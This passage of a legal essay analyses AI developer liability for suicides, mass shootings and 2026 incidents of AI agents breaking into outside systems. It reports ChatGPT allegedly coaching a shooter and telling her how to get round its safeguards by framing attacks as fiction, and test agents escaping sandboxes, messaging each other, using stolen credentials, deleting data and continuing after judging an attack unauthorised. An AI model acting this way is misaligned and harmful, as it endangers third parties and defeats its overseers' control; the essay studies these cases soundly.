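OpenAI answered the Raines' complaint in November 2025, arguing mainly that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). OpenAI said its terms barred under-18s from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and barred everyone from using it for self-harm or evading its safeguards. It also argued that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had thought about suicide for years before he used it. The Raines' lawyer replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in just the way OpenAI had programmed it to work.

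In California, misuse completely defeats a strict liability claim only if it was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI's own terms weaken this defence, because forbidding users to discuss self-harm methods shows that the company foresaw some would try. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. That statement does not establish when the company learned of the problem, which a jury would want to know. Even if the misuse was foreseeable, a jury can reduce damages to reflect the user's share of the fault.

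The terms of use are a weaker defence. California courts generally do not let a manufacturer use a contract to escape strict liability for physical injury, and minors can usually cancel their contracts. The terms may still help OpenAI show that it gave a warning, although few teenagers read them.

Two California laws took effect in January 2026, after Adam Raine's death. The first prevents defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, though they can still dispute causation and foreseeability. The second requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets people injured by violations sue.

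### Proving causation after a suicide

Causation may be OpenAI's best defence. A family has to show that the user would probably have lived if the company had designed the chatbot differently, or at least that the design was a substantial factor in the death. Suicide often follows a combination of illness, family trouble, isolation and access to a method. Despair may also lead someone to use a chatbot heavily, so heavy use before a death does not prove that the use contributed to it.

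ChatGPT has so many users that some could die by suicide after using it without it having caused their deaths. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users, that was more than a million people a week. Some of them would have died whatever ChatGPT told them, and it may have helped others to stay alive. A family that sues therefore needs evidence of how ChatGPT affected their relative, as well as evidence about the product.

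Chat logs provide an unusual amount of evidence about whether a chatbot contributed to a user's suicide. A jury can read when the user first mentioned suicide, how the chatbot replied, and whether the user became more determined as they talked. Logs that show a chatbot discouraging a boy from talking to his parents would be far more persuasive than a record of many hours online. But logs can't show what the user would have done without the chatbot, and experts will disagree about that.

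Families face a further legal obstacle because courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that breaks the causal chain between a defendant's negligence and the death. Under *Tate v. Canonica*, a 1960 California appeals decision, a negligent defendant is not liable if the person understood what they were doing and could have controlled the impulse. The defendant may be liable if its negligence caused a mental condition that made the impulse uncontrollable. If the defendant meant to cause serious distress, the family has to show only that the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide.

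This rule may explain why so many of the complaints allege that ChatGPT caused a delusional disorder, since it would be easier to satisfy for a user who had lost touch with reality than for one who calmly planned his death over several weeks. The families can argue that a 1960 rule about human defendants does not suit a product that takes part in the planning. If a California appeals court agrees, its decision could matter more to the families than the dispute over what counts as a product.

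### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly treats software as a product. It covers AI systems whether they run on a device or through the cloud, so a developer cannot avoid it by calling its system a service. EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after that date. Older products remain under the 1985 directive, but a substantial modification, possibly including a major software update, can bring a product under the new rules.

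Liability under the Directive is strict. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider foreseeable use, the needs of the people the product is meant for, the effects of any ability to keep learning, and relevant safety rules, including those on cybersecurity. If the manufacturer keeps control of a product after selling it, for example by supplying updates, it can be liable for defects that arise later.

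Only individuals can claim under the Directive. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological injury, property damage, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. A user who develops a diagnosed illness after months of talking to a chatbot could therefore claim, but one who was merely upset could not. The Directive does not cover discrimination, invasion of privacy or purely financial loss, though a victim may have a claim under other laws.

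It is unclear whether the Directive covers harm caused by a chatbot's words. Its preamble distinguishes software from information, which is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product merely because it had printed harmful advice to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours rather than minutes. A chatbot developer might argue that a dangerous answer is also just information. The better reading is probably that the defect lies in the software, which generates the answer for a particular user, but no court has decided this under the new rules.

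### Evidence and presumptions of defect

The person who sues normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Few patients or parents can do that for a language model, so the Directive helps them in several ways.

Once a claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

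- the company fails to disclose evidence as ordered;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use.

If the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that typically results from such a defect, the court must also presume causation. When technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant has to show only that a defect or the causal link is likely, and the court then presumes it. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

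The final rule could help most with opaque models. It may help less in suicide cases, where the difficulty comes partly from the person's life rather than the technology, and a court might decide that the rule does not cover it. A company may also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although EU countries can restrict that defence.

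The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have created similar rules on disclosure and causation for fault-based claims, including some that product liability does not cover. In February 2025 the Commission said it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement on it, and did so later that year. Someone who loses a job because of a carelessly built or biased AI system therefore still depends on each country's ordinary rules of proof, along with any help from discrimination or data protection law.

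### A health app built on another company's model

Suppose a start-up licenses a general-purpose model from a developer, fine-tunes it (trains it further) on medical texts, and sells it in an app that assesses symptoms. A user reports sudden weakness in one arm. The app tells her that she probably has a trapped nerve and can wait until Monday. She is having a stroke, and the delay leaves her permanently disabled.

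In a real dispute of this kind, a Florida pastor has sued OpenAI directly, alleging that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. In the example, the start-up is another possible defendant.

| Question | California | EU, for an app marketed after 9 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
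| Is the app a product? | Unsettled | Yes |
| Can she sue the start-up? | Yes, for negligence and, if the app is a product, under strict liability | Yes, as the manufacturer |
| Can she sue the developer? | Yes, if it was careless; under strict liability, if the model was defective or the developer substantially helped to integrate it | Yes, if the model was a defective component that made the app defective |
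| What must she prove? | Causation and injury, plus a defect or carelessness | A defect, damage and causation, with the help of presumptions |
| How does she get evidence? | Through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial | Through a court order, once her claim is plausible |

The start-up is easier to hold liable in both Europe and California. It chose the medical purpose, advertised the app and could have tested it on the symptoms of a stroke. If it broke EU medical device rules meant to prevent this kind of mistake, a European court would presume that the app was defective. In California, the breach of a safety statute would also help her negligence claim.

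To hold the developer responsible, the user has to trace the error to the original model. Her experts could ask the model the same question before and after fine-tuning. If only the fine-tuned version gives the dangerous answer, the start-up's training is the likely cause. If both versions give it, the developer can reply that it sold a general-purpose model and told customers not to use it for diagnosis without further safeguards. That reply would be less convincing if the developer's own engineers had helped to build the app, as Garcia alleged of Google. The Directive also gives a component maker a defence if the defect came from the design of the final product or from its manufacturer's instructions.

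In either place, the delay in her treatment could also weaken her claim. If treatment would have come too late even without the app's advice, the advice did not cause her disability. If the app clearly told her to call an ambulance for sudden weakness and she ignored it, she may receive lower damages or lose the case.

A developer that gave the model away may not be liable, because the Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If volunteers had published the model, the user could not sue them under the Directive, but the start-up would still be liable for defects in the model it built into its product. The exemption does not cover software supplied for a price, or in exchange for personal data that the supplier uses for more than security or compatibility. Courts will have to decide how it applies to a company that releases a free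 model to attract customers to its paid services. California negligence law has no equivalent exemption, although a developer that sells nothing is harder to sue under strict liability.

If both companies are liable under the Directive, the user can recover the full amount from either, and neither can use its terms of service to limit what it owes her. The companies can then argue over how to split the cost. Their licence may require the start-up to reimburse the developer for any claims, but if the start-up is insolvent, the developer would have to bear the whole cost itself.

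## Help given to users who commit crimes

In the suicide cases, the chatbot user was the person who died. When a user attacks someone else, courts are usually reluctant to make a company pay for a crime that the user chose to commit. Victims of two mass shootings are asking American judges to do so anyway. One shooting took place at Florida State University (FSU) in April 2025, the other in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. The accused man in Florida and the attacker in Canada had both used ChatGPT. OpenAI says it could not have known about the Florida plan, but it had banned the Canadian attacker's account eight months before the attack.

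### The Florida State University shooting

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded at least five near the student union at Florida State University. PBS reported in May 2026 that the accused, a student named Phoenix Ikner, had pleaded not guilty to murder and that prosecutors intended to seek the death penalty.

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI on 21 April 2026. Accounts of what Ikner asked ChatGPT differ slightly. Investigators say he asked about the best gun and ammunition, and the best time and place on campus to kill the most people, according to Central Florida Public Media (2026). Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) reports that he asked what time to go to campus to encounter more people. Fortune (2026) reports that he also asked whether a gun would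 be useful at short range.

The exact wording of Ikner's question could matter a great deal in court. He could have asked when the student union is busiest for an innocent reason, such as handing out leaflets, but asking when he could kill the most people there would have announced a crime. The published summaries do not show which he asked, or how clear his purpose was from the whole conversation.

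Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the Florida State University shooting, sued OpenAI and Ikner in a Florida federal court in May 2026 (*Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*). She argues that OpenAI should have designed ChatGPT to alert someone when police might need to investigate a specific plan for imminent harm. Reese Gourley, who survived the shooting, sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

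OpenAI has asked the Florida court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Joshi has replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct. The suit still appears to be pending, and there is no sign yet of criminal charges against OpenAI.

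### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before shooting herself.

OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account in June 2025, but she opened another and kept using ChatGPT, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI employees had flagged the banned account at the time, according to The News International's *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from Tumbler Ridge shooting victims* (2026). The company did not tell the police, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" for that. The ban shows that OpenAI had already judged her use of ChatGPT unacceptable, though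 Altman's letter doesn't prove that the company had a legal duty to tell the police.

The magazine Mother Jones made some of her conversations public, and CP24 summarised its findings. ChatGPT reportedly called an ammunition device she had 3D-printed "super cute" and later advised her on improving it. It also reportedly told her how to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. It says ChatGPT refused more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

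Families of the victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting filed seven suits against OpenAI in federal court in northern California. In September, school staff and students who were present at the shooting filed 30 more (Chiang, 2026, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*). British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits because it had walked away from mediation (Winnipeg Free Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). The province filed its own suit later that month.

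On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of most of the chat logs, but let the parties propose keeping the passages on weapons and explosives under seal. In September, and again on 7 December, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suits. Corley has not decided whether the company is liable.

### Aiding and abetting

Someone who helps another person commit a wrong can be liable for it alongside the wrongdoer. A civil plaintiff must usually prove both knowledge and substantial help, as in Megan Garcia's claim against Google. In *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), a federal appeals court held a woman liable after her longtime live-in partner killed a homeowner during a burglary. She was not there and had not planned the killing, but she had kept the accounts for his stolen goods.

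Criminal law generally requires more. Florida treats anyone who "aids, abets or counsels" a crime as a principal, so a helper can receive the same punishment as the person who carried it out. Uthmeier relied on that rule when he said ChatGPT would face a first-degree murder charge "if that bot were a person", according to Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role*.

The comparison leaves out intent, which would be the hardest thing to prove in such a prosecution. ChatGPT is not a legal person, and an accomplice in Florida must intend the crime to happen. A company can commit crimes, but ordinarily only through people who act for it, so prosecutors would probably need to show that someone at OpenAI intended Ikner to kill. Nothing made public so far suggests that anyone did.

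Uthmeier's office has subpoenaed OpenAI's policies and training materials on threats to harm others, and its policies on reporting crimes, according to The Journal's *Florida's attorney general launches criminal probe into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*. Those records would be more useful for proving carelessness than a shared intention to kill. Florida punishes some deaths caused by "culpable negligence" as manslaughter, but prosecutors would have to prove, beyond reasonable doubt, something close to a reckless disregard for human life.

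Civil plaintiffs face a lower standard of proof than prosecutors. Victims and families in the Tumbler Ridge cases accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting. To win on aiding and abetting, they must show that their claim succeeds despite two Supreme Court rulings in favour of technology companies, or persuade the judge that neither ruling applies.

### *Twitter v. Taamneh* and *Cox v. Sony*

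In 2017 a gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub on behalf of the Islamic State group (ISIS). Relatives of one victim, Nawras Alassaf, sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under a federal statute that allows suits against people who aid and abet international terrorism by "knowingly providing substantial assistance". They argued that the companies had known for years that ISIS used their platforms to recruit and raise money, and that their algorithms had recommended its posts.

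In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for social media companies sued by the family of a man killed in an ISIS attack. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in another's wrong. The companies knew that terrorists were among their users, but the family had not tied the companies' services closely to the attack. The algorithms matched all kinds of content with users likely to want it. Thomas described the companies' relationship with ISIS as "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent", the same as their relationship with everyone else. He also found that such companies have no general duty to cut off customers after learning that they used the service for crime.

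Thomas left open the possibility that a company could be liable if it provided a routine service in an unusual way or deliberately promoted a terrorist group's posts. He also explained that courts weigh knowledge and assistance together, so very direct help can partly make up for weaker proof of knowledge.

*Cox v. Sony*, decided on 25 March 2026, concerned an internet provider, Cox, that knew music companies had repeatedly reported particular subscribers for illegal downloading but kept serving those subscribers. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion, but the Supreme Court reversed the verdict, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains. Under the majority's rule, a provider is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it intended the infringement. A plaintiff can prove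 intent by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or offered a service "tailored to that infringement", which broadly means one with no substantial lawful use.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had narrowed the law without good reason. She would have left open other theories of liability, including aiding and abetting. The Congressional Research Service expects the decision to make it harder to sue AI companies over infringement by their users.

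Neither ruling directly controls the shooting cases, because *Taamneh* interpreted a terrorism statute and *Cox* interpreted copyright law, while the claims over the shootings depend mainly on state tort law or, possibly for Tumbler Ridge, the law of British Columbia. *Taamneh* is the bigger obstacle for the plaintiffs, because Thomas took his test from general tort principles that state courts also use. *Cox* is easier to distinguish, because the majority relied partly on Congress's practice of stating expressly when it wants one party to be liable for another's infringement.

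### When the company's own model writes the help

OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT is a general service like Twitter or an internet connection. The company offers it to everyone on much the same terms, and most people use it lawfully. Like a phone company, OpenAI knows that some users will be violent, but it rarely knows which ones. Facts about guns and busy places are also available in manuals and on maps. If knowing that some users will misuse a product made a company an accomplice, hardly anyone could safely offer a tool that millions of people use.

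The plaintiffs' best reply is that a model takes part in a user's crime by composing the help. ISIS members wrote their own posts, and Cox's subscribers chose and downloaded their own songs. ChatGPT, by contrast, generated new answers to one person's questions. If the Mother Jones report is accurate, ChatGPT also gave Van Rootselaar encouragement and technical advice on a specific device. That is much closer to what a human accomplice does than anything the defendants did in *Taamneh*.

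A 1997 appeals case, *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises*, shows both the strength of this reply and its main weakness. A hired killer had followed a published manual for contract killers when he murdered three people. The court let the victims' families sue the publisher for aiding and abetting, and held that the First Amendment did not protect detailed instructions for murder in those circumstances. But the publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended criminals to use the book, and an AI developer is unlikely to concede the same about its model.

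So the reply works well on assistance but less well on knowledge. A tailored answer can be substantial help, but if software produces it, nobody at the company may know that the conversation exists. Because of the ban, the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs have better evidence of knowledge than Joshi seems to have. They may still have to show what staff knew about Van Rootselaar's intentions, since staff could have known in June that she was writing disturbing messages without knowing that she planned to attack a school. They may also have to show whether anyone connected the new account with the old one.

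### Negligence towards someone who never used the product

Negligence is a better fit because the plaintiff has to show that a reasonably careful developer would have foreseen this kind of harm and done more to prevent it, not that anyone at OpenAI knew about the plan.

American courts generally do not require people to protect strangers from someone else's crimes, but that changes if the defendant's own conduct created or increased the danger. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered a cash prize to the first listener to reach a disc jockey who was driving around the area. Two teenagers racing to catch him forced another car off the road and killed its driver. California's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against the station because the reckless driving was a foreseeable result of its broadcasts. The court also rejected a First Amendment defence.

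Victims of a shooting can argue that OpenAI likewise created a danger by releasing a chatbot that would help plan an attack. OpenAI can answer that the radio station urged all its listeners to hurry, while ChatGPT was responding to someone who already wanted to kill. That answer is more persuasive if the logs show that the attacker arrived with a finished plan than if they show that her plans developed over months of conversation. In her December ruling, Corley treated ChatGPT's responses to someone who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems as central to the cases.

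Like a suicide, a deliberate crime can break the causal chain, but it normally does not if the risk of that crime is what made the conduct careless. A hotel that leaves its guests' doors unlocked, for example, can still be liable for a burglary. As in the suicide cases, OpenAI's own rules suggest that it foresaw the general danger, but they do not show that it could have foreseen this attack.

The jury would still have to decide whether OpenAI took reasonable care. The company could use the 1,800 refusals as evidence that its safeguards worked most of the time. The plaintiffs could use them to argue that its systems repeatedly recognised unacceptable requests from one person, and that a careful company would have acted on the pattern. The plaintiffs would also have to prove that better safeguards would probably have prevented some of the deaths or injuries, which would be difficult if the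 attacker could have found equally useful information elsewhere.

Ramakrishnan has proposed a change that would make carelessness easier to prove. He argues that if a model behaves much as a human criminal or intentional wrongdoer would, courts should let the case go to a jury without further evidence that the developer failed to take reasonable care. A model that coached an attacker might meet this test. But no court has to accept the proposal, and the plaintiff would still have to prove that the coaching caused the attack.

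Many of the 30 suits filed in September may face another problem because they come from people who witnessed the attack. Negligence law often limits claims for emotional distress to people who were in physical danger or saw a close relative hurt. British Columbia's suit may be even harder to win, because a province cannot suffer a physical injury and the duty of care is much narrower for financial loss.

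### The duty to warn and the *Tarasoff* case

The families in Canada also argue that OpenAI should have alerted the authorities. This claim does not depend on how ChatGPT answered, because OpenAI might have had information that could have saved lives even if the chatbot had refused every request.

The usual starting point is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university therapist that he intended to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but she was easy to identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist asked the campus police to detain him. Officers questioned Poddar, thought he was rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her in October 1969.

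California's Supreme Court held that a therapist who realises, or by professional standards should realise, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking another step. The law generally imposes no duty to protect strangers from other people, but the court made an exception because of the special relationship between therapist and patient.

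Later law narrowed the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a boy who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood, and he then killed one. The court found no duty to warn because he had not threatened an identifiable victim. A California statute now limits therapists' liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable person. In 1991, a Florida appeals court refused to adopt the *Tarasoff* duty at all, although the state has since required mental health professionals to report some threats to the police.

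OpenAI used this history in its December motion, telling the court that it does not have the same "special duty to warn as a psychotherapist", Bot Mutiny reports. A chatbot has no professional training in judging danger, and its developer has never met the user. If judges extended the duty to every company that might see a threat, the police could receive a flood of reports about novelists, angry teenagers and people in distress. Users might also stop discussing violent thoughts with a service that often tells them to seek help.

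The comparison with therapists is stronger once a person at the company has reviewed an account and found it dangerous. A court could limit the duty to those cases, so that developers would not have to treat every violent prompt as an emergency. But that would give companies a reason to review fewer accounts. Ramakrishnan describes a similar problem, in which liability discourages developers from looking for risks. A court could reduce this incentive by holding companies responsible for what a reasonable review would have found, as *Tarasoff* does for therapists.

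Privacy law does not always stop an AI developer from reporting a user to the authorities. The US Stored Communications Act restricts the disclosure of electronic messages, but it lets a provider tell the authorities about an emergency if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. In her ruling on the chat logs, Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT.

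A separate California suit is factually closer to *Tarasoff* because it involves identifiable people. A woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that ChatGPT reinforced the delusions of a man who was stalking her. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT*, she also alleges that OpenAI had once deactivated his account after flagging it for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity, but did not warn the people named in his chats or keep him off the service. If she can prove this, OpenAI could not argue that it had no one in particular to warn.

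### A user who wants a weapon of mass destruction

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that he wants to release a dangerous pathogen in a city, and the model helps him. The main US laws that might apply to the developer require different degrees of fault:

| Law | What it covers | Fault required |
|---|---|---|
| Federal ban on weapons instruction | Teaching someone to make or use a weapon of mass destruction | Intent that someone use the teaching for a violent federal crime, or knowledge that the recipient plans to |
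| Material support for terrorism | Advice, training or other help with listed crimes, including biological and chemical weapons offences | Knowledge or intent that the help will serve such a crime |
| Export controls | Sending controlled technology abroad or to some foreign nationals without a licence; supporting foreign weapons programmes | None for some civil penalties; knowledge for the broader weapons rules |
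| Negligence | Carelessly exposing people to a foreseeable physical injury | Lack of reasonable care |

The ban on weapons instruction fits the example most closely, and it can apply even if the user never carries out an attack. But as in the Florida murder investigation, it would be hard to prove that the company knew what the user intended. The user told the model his purpose, and a human teacher who heard it would know enough to be guilty, but courts have not held that a company knows whatever a user types into its software. A prosecutor would have a much better case if employees saw the conversation and let it continue.

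Choosing not to investigate users may not protect a developer from liability for helping them commit crimes. Under the doctrine of wilful blindness, a defendant who believes that a fact is very probably true and deliberately avoids confirming it counts as knowing it. A general awareness that some users might want weapons would probably not count as knowledge, but switching off an alert to avoid learning about a particular user might.

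Victims could use the terrorism statute from *Taamneh* to sue for aiding and abetting only if the attack was an act of international terrorism that a designated foreign terrorist organisation committed, planned or authorised. People injured by an attacker acting alone would mostly depend on negligence. Foreseeability should be easier to prove than in the shooting cases, since several frontier developers test their models for this danger. Who would pay for injuries on that scale is a separate problem.

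If the police stop the user before anyone gets hurt, nobody has a negligence claim for physical injury. General US law also does not require a developer that discovers the plan to report it. The federal crime of misprision applies only after someone has committed a felony, and courts require an active step to conceal it, not just silence. Britain has a stricter rule for terrorism, where people commit a crime if they have information they know or believe might help prevent an attack and withhold it from the authorities without a reasonable excuse.

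## Security: AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems

In the shooting cases, a person decided to commit a crime and used a chatbot for help. In 2026 several developers disclosed that their own AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by operating software) had broken into other organisations' computers without being told to. A person who did this would probably be committing a crime. But unauthorised-access laws punish people who intend to gain access, and nothing made public so far suggests that anyone at these companies intended their agents to do so.

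Most of the best-documented intrusions happened while a developer was testing a model's hacking abilities. Developers switch off some safeguards for these tests to measure the most a model can do. The model should attack only practice targets, usually in an environment with no internet access.

| Developer and model | What the agents accessed | When it happened | When the developer found out | When it told the victim |
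|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, mainly an internal research model | Internal datasets and credentials at Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July | 21 July |
| OpenAI, internal agent | Non-public files on an Australian Medicare portal | 19 June 2026 | By 12 August | 10 September |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | A company's credentials and user data, some of which it deleted | April 2026 or later | 24 July | 27 July |
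| Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5 | A security company's credentials and database | April 2026 or later | 24 July | 27 July |
| Anthropic, internal research model | One company's online application | April 2026 or later | 24 July | 27 July |
| Anthropic, early Claude Opus 4.6 | Outside organisations' systems | January 2026 | August | By September |

Anthropic could not reach one of its first three victims on 27 July, but it has since notified everyone affected.

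### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. In early July OpenAI was testing several models on 898 hacking exercises, including 198 that none of its models had solved. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were stuck got out of the test environment, left messages for one another and looked for answers on other companies' systems. They entered Hugging Face's servers partly by using its users' login credentials.

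Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes more than 17,000 recorded actions, and access to a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials. OpenAI later found that some agents had also copied private test data into a public dataset. OpenAI (2026) added in updates to its first announcement that its models had used four accounts on four other services during the incident.

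Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, reported it to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, a day after an alert about unusual activity on its network. By then the agents had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

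In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet when it should not have been able to do either. In early July heavy agent traffic knocked out an internal service. Security staff repaired it and the tests resumed, but the managers who handled the outage did not know about the agents' message board. One agent wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", and then carried on. Other agents refused to take part.

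### The Australian Medicare portal

In the Medicare case, OpenAI had given the agent an ordinary research task, studying medical spending, but the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. When it could not get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

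OpenAI told Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. It emailed this information at 2.42 a.m. to an inbox for public tips, and staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

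Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in late September and complained to Sam Altman about the delay. He said no personal information was believed to have been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026). Hollingworth's *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (2026) reported that three other government systems may also have been compromised.

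By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June, according to Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). One agent took 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had blocked its first attempt. Another made a payment from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. By 26 September OpenAI had warned more than 100 organisations, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

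In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE, the company said it had historically treated misalignment, meaning behaviour that a model's developer did not intend, "largely as a research question". This may explain some of the delay, because a researcher who finds such behaviour may describe it in a paper months later, while a security team would normally call the victim.

### The cases at Anthropic, Meta and Google

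OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes intrusions during tests that an outside company, Irregular, built. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither of the organisations that Anthropic first reached had noticed an intrusion.

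The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company and continued. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, and kept concluding that it was in a simulation. The internal research model stopped once it decided that its target was real.

In July Anthropic described these events as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. It later withdrew that explanation in a fuller assessment, which also disclosed the fourth case. Anthropic now thought the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet.

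The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported a separate case on 4 August. Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In this case, the model was meant to have internet access.

Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported Meta's case in August, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

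### What unauthorised-access laws require

The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which covers almost any computer connected to the internet. Its basic offence is intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. The official text on govinfo sets out a more serious offence for someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage. Penalties range from up to a year in prison for simple trespassing to life if intentional damage causes a death, according to the Congressional Research Service.

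Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to use a computer with intent to gain access to programs or data, if the person knows that the access is unauthorised. The person doesn't need to have a particular target in mind. For the more serious offences, which involve impairing a computer or risking serious damage, recklessness about the result can be enough, but the person must still know that the act is unauthorised.

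Australia's Criminal Code has a similar basic offence. The defendant must intentionally cause access to restricted data, which broadly means data behind an access control, and must know that the access is unauthorised. Lack of permission would be easy to prove in the Medicare case, because Services Australia's *Report a cyber security system risk* invites people to report weaknesses but does not allow them to test the agency's systems.

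### Whose intention counts

The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face* observes that a human employee of OpenAI who did what its agents did at Hugging Face would probably have broken the American statute. But an agent is not a legal person, so prosecutors would probably have to show, as in the Florida murder investigation, that someone at OpenAI intended the crime. OpenAI's staff told the agents to hack practice software and never chose Hugging Face as a target.

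No court has decided how to judge intent when a program breaks into a system on its own. The nearest ruling is *Amazon v. Perplexity*, which the Ninth Circuit decided on 4 August 2026. Amazon wanted to keep out Perplexity's browser assistant, which can shop on Amazon for its users. At the hearing, Judge John Hinderaker asked, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?", according to Stockopedia. The court avoided that question by ruling that it was "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers" (quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). It lifted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity and sent the case back to the trial court.

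That reasoning helps developers whose customers direct an agent. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that in the Amazon case, the user's own browser communicated with Amazon's servers, and the assistant could not work without the user's directions. OpenAI ran the agents itself, with no customer directing them, so a court could more easily find that the access was OpenAI's. The prosecution would still have to prove that OpenAI intended the access.

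### Corporate knowledge and recklessness

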